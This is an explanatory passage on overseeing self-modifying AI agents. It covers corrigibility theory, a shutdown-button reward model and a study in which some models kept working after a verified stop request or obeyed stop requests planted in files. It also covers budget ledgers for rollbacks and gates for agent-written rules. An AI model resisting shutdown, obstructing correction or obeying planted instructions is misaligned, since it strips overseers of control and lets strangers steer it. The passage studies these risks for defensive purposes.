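Some researchers expect capable agents to resist correction on purpose. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that almost any advanced system with a goal will protect that goal from change unless its designers prevent this. A system that wants to win chess games will win fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the same argument, Omohundro allows a few unusual exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself value revenge in order to deter attackers. He also warns that a powerful system will treat barriers as problems to solve. For example, if it can't edit its own code, it might build another program to do the work.

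The argument also applies to rollback. Restoring a checkpoint would reverse any change in the agent's goals since it was saved. Even if the goals hadn't changed, the agent would lose skills and knowledge gained since then that help it pursue them.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It must let them alter it or switch it off, must not deceive them, and should repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems. A corrigible agent that rewrites its harness would therefore have to keep the restore command working.

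They study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent earns its ordinary reward if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. For example, suppose that carrying on is worth 100 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but the effort reduces the value of carrying on to 90. Its expected reward is then:

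| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent does best by obstructing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving until someone presses the button. Only a balanced reward removes both incentives, but it also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. The agent would edit its own code for one extra unit of reward even if the edit happened to break the button.

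Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, and later papers disagree on how close a design can come. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the formal requirements across a class of problems in which the agent can tamper with its reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that meets four of the five, and an extension for the fifth, which concerns new agents that the system creates.

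Soares and colleagues also object to relying on restraints, because a system that wants to resist might find a way around them that its makers overlooked. This is a good reason to keep working on corrigibility, but a perfectly cooperative agent could still delete its checkpoints to save space, so an operator needs restraints in either case.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theory shows agents will resist shutdown. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one goal, but the agent may also care about human welfare or preferences, and these goals can outweigh that advantage. Thorstad also finds the evidence thin. In one well-known experiment, the three most capable models kept working past a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared in the three models they tried once the instructions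 explained how to shut down.

### Whether current agents stop when told

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether seven current models would stop when asked. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and gave the model a tool for checking whether the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% during recorded sessions with developers.

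Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a shutdown request and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Where models gave a reason, they usually said they doubted the request or wanted to finish the task. These reasons may not be the real causes, but they show little sign of self-preservation.

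The study measured stopping, not rollback, but a restore usually begins with a stop. An agent that keeps working while someone restores its files can leave a mix of old and new versions. The operator should therefore have the harness end the agent's process, which doesn't require the agent's consent.

### Misusing the power to go back

People who can restore old versions can also do harm. A fraudster who got access to the support company's restore command could bring back the prompt that contains the refund rule. A manager could quietly remove a change that made the agent tell customers about billing errors. A nervous operator might undo so many good changes that the agent never improves.

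Biyani and colleagues' results show how easily a stranger could abuse a power to stop agents. In one set of tests, they hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during command-line tasks. The agents should have ignored these requests. The table compares the share they obeyed with the share of genuine stop requests that the same models failed to obey on such tasks.

| Model | Disobeyed genuine requests, with a way to check them | Disobeyed genuine requests, without a check | Obeyed planted requests, without a check |
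|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most models either obeyed strangers or ignored their operators when they had no way to check who sent a request. Adding a way to check reduced how often every model except DeepSeek disobeyed genuine requests. Rollback commands need the same kind of authentication.

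Authentication proves who gave an order, but not that the order was a good idea. The company could make a restored version pass the same tests as any new one, which would stop the fraudster's plan if one of the tests covered refunds without receipts. It could also require a second person to approve large rollbacks, and log who ordered each one and why. If it takes a snapshot before every restore, as Hermes does, it can recover a good change that the restore removed.

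### Budgets and permissions after a rollback

A restore can also give an agent back powers that it had used up or lost. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two copies of itself. If each copy inherits the full budget, the pair can spend 200 units without either exceeding its limit. A careless rollback has the same effect. If an agent spends 90 units and someone then restores its earlier version, that version can spend another 100.

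Zhu and Wang call each approved version a generation. Its identity combines a fingerprint of its code and settings with its parent and a serial number that the system never reuses. Two generations can therefore have identical code but different permissions. A ledger outside the agents' reach records what each may do, and a program called a broker checks every protected action, such as a payment, against it. The ledger enforces the rule

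$$c + \sum_g b_g \le B,$$

where $B$ is the original budget, $c$ is everything that all generations have spent from it, and $b_g$ is what each active generation $g$ may still spend. It handles four kinds of change:

- **Replacement.** The new generation takes over at most what is left, and the old one loses its permissions in the same step.
- **Fork.** The old generation stops, and its copies divide what is left between them.
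- **Revocation.** Cancelling a generation's authority cancels that of all its descendants. A copy that was offline finds out when it next tries to act.
- **Rollback.** The old code returns as a new generation, which needs fresh approval and can receive only what is left.

For example, an agent with a budget of 100 spends 25 and forks into two copies with budgets of 40 and 35. The first copy spends 30, and the company rolls it back to the original code. The restored copy has the same code as the agent that started with 100, but it can spend at most 10. Total spending is at most 25 + 30 + 10 + 35 = 100.

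Zhu and Wang prove that a rollback can't revive old approvals or spent budgets, and that a revoked generation's descendants can't take new protected actions. The proofs depend on ten assumptions, which come down to these:

- Every protected action goes through the broker.
- Agents can't forge identities or approvals, and someone outside the agent's control approves each new generation.
- The ledger knows every generation's parent, and nobody can rewrite its entries or turn them back.
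- A handover happens completely or not at all, and never passes on more than the old generation had left.
- The rules for comparing permissions take every relevant detail into account, such as where a payment goes.
- The ledger checks for revocations before every action and recognises an exact repeat of an earlier payment request.

The ledger must therefore be outside the recovery boundary, like the company's list of destroyed keys. If a restore also reset the ledger, the 90 units already spent would become available again.

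To test their software, Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases and decided in advance that the ledger should allow the 14 harmless ones and deny the 18 harmful ones. They ran each case through two interfaces, and all 64 replays gave the expected result. A rule that checked each new generation separately against its parent's limit got 29 of the 32 cases right, but it let copies duplicate a budget. A rule that required new authorisation after any code change blocked all 32 cases, including the harmless ones.

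The researchers wrote both the software and the test cases, so a perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, not that the rules cover everything a real agent might do. The proofs also assume that callers are verified, but the prototype doesn't verify them. Zhu and Wang also connected it to the Darwin Gödel Machine, but tested it there on one edit they had prepared, not on changes the system had chosen. Their method doesn't cover merging two copies into one, and it can't recover money that an agent has already spent.

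### Letting the agent write rules but not approve them

The ledger controls what a new version may do, but someone still has to decide whether the new version is any good. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let an agent write its own rules while separate software decides which ones to keep. The cycle has four steps:

1. After each turn, the software scores the agent's progress.
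2. If the scores suggest trouble, it leaves a notice in a shared workspace.
3. The agent can read the notice, study what went wrong and write a rule to prevent it.
4. The software tests the rule and either keeps it or retires it.

The agent can write rules, use the workspace and follow any rule in force, including one still on trial. It can't edit the evaluator that scores it, the gate that accepts or rejects rules, the saved test cases or the records of why the gate kept each rule. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't try to get around these limits, so the design protects against bad rules but not against a hostile agent.

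The gate tests a rule by replaying up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where something went well. Scores run from 0 to 1. The rule must raise the score it was meant to fix by at least 0.05 in one of the failures, and no score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more.

Over 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. It rejected 383 after replay, including 211 that had fixed the problem that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. An operator who checked only whether each rule fixed its own problem would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful rules is probably higher, since the gate checked at most two protected cases each time.

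Agents scored higher with the harness than without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were large enough to rule out chance. In the largest comparison, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test an agent that keeps every rule it writes, so the gain may come from the rules rather than the gate. Runs with the harness cost 1.72 times as much and took about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

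When replay was impossible, the gate could only apply a weaker test, checking whether the problem became rarer over the next three sessions. The command-line tasks relied entirely on this test, and the gate never retired a rule on them.

Rules that each pass their own test can also do harm together. In one run, the agent's advantage over the version without a harness fell from 0.017 in the first quarter to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The software also retested the whole set of rules, but it looked for drops of 0.05 in single saved cases, so it couldn't detect a small decline spread over many tasks. In this situation there may be no single rule to undo, and an operator might do better to restore an earlier set of rules or remove rules in groups.

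### Enough evidence to adopt a change

Tests like these depend on the evaluator, which may itself favour bad changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes to measure that bias and subtract it. For each proposed change, the operator scores one set of test cases with the everyday evaluator. On a separate set, it compares that evaluator with a more trustworthy one, such as a panel of people. The operator adopts the change only if

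$$\bar d - h - (\bar w + k) \ge \delta,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average improvement that the everyday evaluator found, $\bar w$ is the average amount by which it overrated the change, $h$ and $k$ allow for chance in the two samples, and $\delta$ is the smallest improvement worth having. Every protected ability has to pass a similar test that allows only a small loss.

The paper tests this in a November 2026 simulation with no real agents. Each simulated campaign has ten proposed changes, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good change improves the true score by 0.25, a harmful one lowers it by 0.10, and $\delta$ is 0.05. If the evaluator overrates every change by 0.25, a harmful change appears to improve the score by 0.15. With 5,000 cases in each sample, $h$ is about 0.045 and $k$ about 0.09 for the first change in a campaign. The naive rule, which doesn't correct for bias, gives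 0.15 − 0.045 = 0.105 and adopts the harmful change. The corrected rule gives 0.105 − 0.34 = −0.235 and rejects it.

| Evaluator's bias | Cases per sample | Campaigns that adopted a harmful change, naive rule | Campaigns that adopted a harmful change, corrected rule | Good changes adopted, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 5,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 76.2% |
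| 0.25 | 5,000 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 65.7% |
| 0.25 | 20,000 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 100% |

With a bias of 0.25 and 5,000 cases, the corrected rule adopted 65.7% of good changes, so the operator would have lost about a third of them to keep out the harmful ones. The naive rule adopted every good change, and it was also safe when the bias was 0.10 or less, because a harmful change then looked no better than neutral. The correction therefore matters most when the evaluator is heavily biased, which an operator may not know in advance.

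The correction fails if the operator measures the bias on unrepresentative cases. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated changes by 0.25 in the real test but only by 0.05 in the cases used to measure its bias, and all 3,000 campaigns adopted a harmful change. Good measurements also require many cases. The rule has to get stricter with each new change, because an agent that keeps proposing changes will eventually get a bad one through by luck. For an effect 0.10 above the threshold, the paper's planning formula requires about 85,000 cases per measure for the first change and 232,000 for the hundredth. A support company couldn't collect that many human judgements for a rule about receipts, so it would have to accept larger margins, fewer automatic changes or a weaker guarantee.

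If each change may lower a protected ability by up to 0.02 relative to the previous version, ten changes can lower it by 0.20 even if every change passes. The paper therefore compares improvements with the current version but protected abilities with a fixed older version, which the operator can replace only after a separate test. This would also catch the kind of slow decline that Tayebati and colleagues observed, if the tests measured it.

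### Enough evidence to reverse one

Before a change is adopted, the operator can keep the old version if the evidence is inconclusive. Once the change is in use, waiting for more evidence leaves it in place. The paper recommends an intermediate stage in which the new version handles a limited share of the work. The operator decides in advance what would end the trial and who has the authority to end it, and the agent may not change itself during the trial.

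An operator who reacts quickly will sometimes roll back needlessly, while one who waits for certainty will let harm continue. Suppose the support company's daily refund count normally follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a bad rule raises the average to 115. The company restores the old version whenever a day's count exceeds a threshold. Suppose it gets one bad rule every 100 days, and loses one day's worth of work for each needless rollback and each day of delay.

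| Threshold | Needless rollbacks per 100 days | Average days to notice a bad rule | Total cost in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 15.9 | 1.4 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 130 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

The middle threshold is best at these costs, but the lowest would be best if bad refunds were ten times as expensive as lost work. Looking at the same data repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely, so the paper recommends either fixed limits or statistical methods designed for continuous monitoring.

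An operator can also reduce both errors by requiring a second sign of trouble. The Self-Healing Harness flags a possible problem if ten scores pass without progress while the best score is below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best so far. It then checks for a specific failure, such as a wrong tool call. If it finds none, it still notifies the agent but doesn't save the session as evidence for a new rule.

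The response can also be gradual, starting with a temporary restriction, which is less disruptive than a rollback. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt before it restored the old model. The support company could hold refunds requested without receipts whenever the daily count passes 110, and restore the old prompt only if the count stays high or someone finds a false claim. After a false alarm, it would only have to release the held payments.
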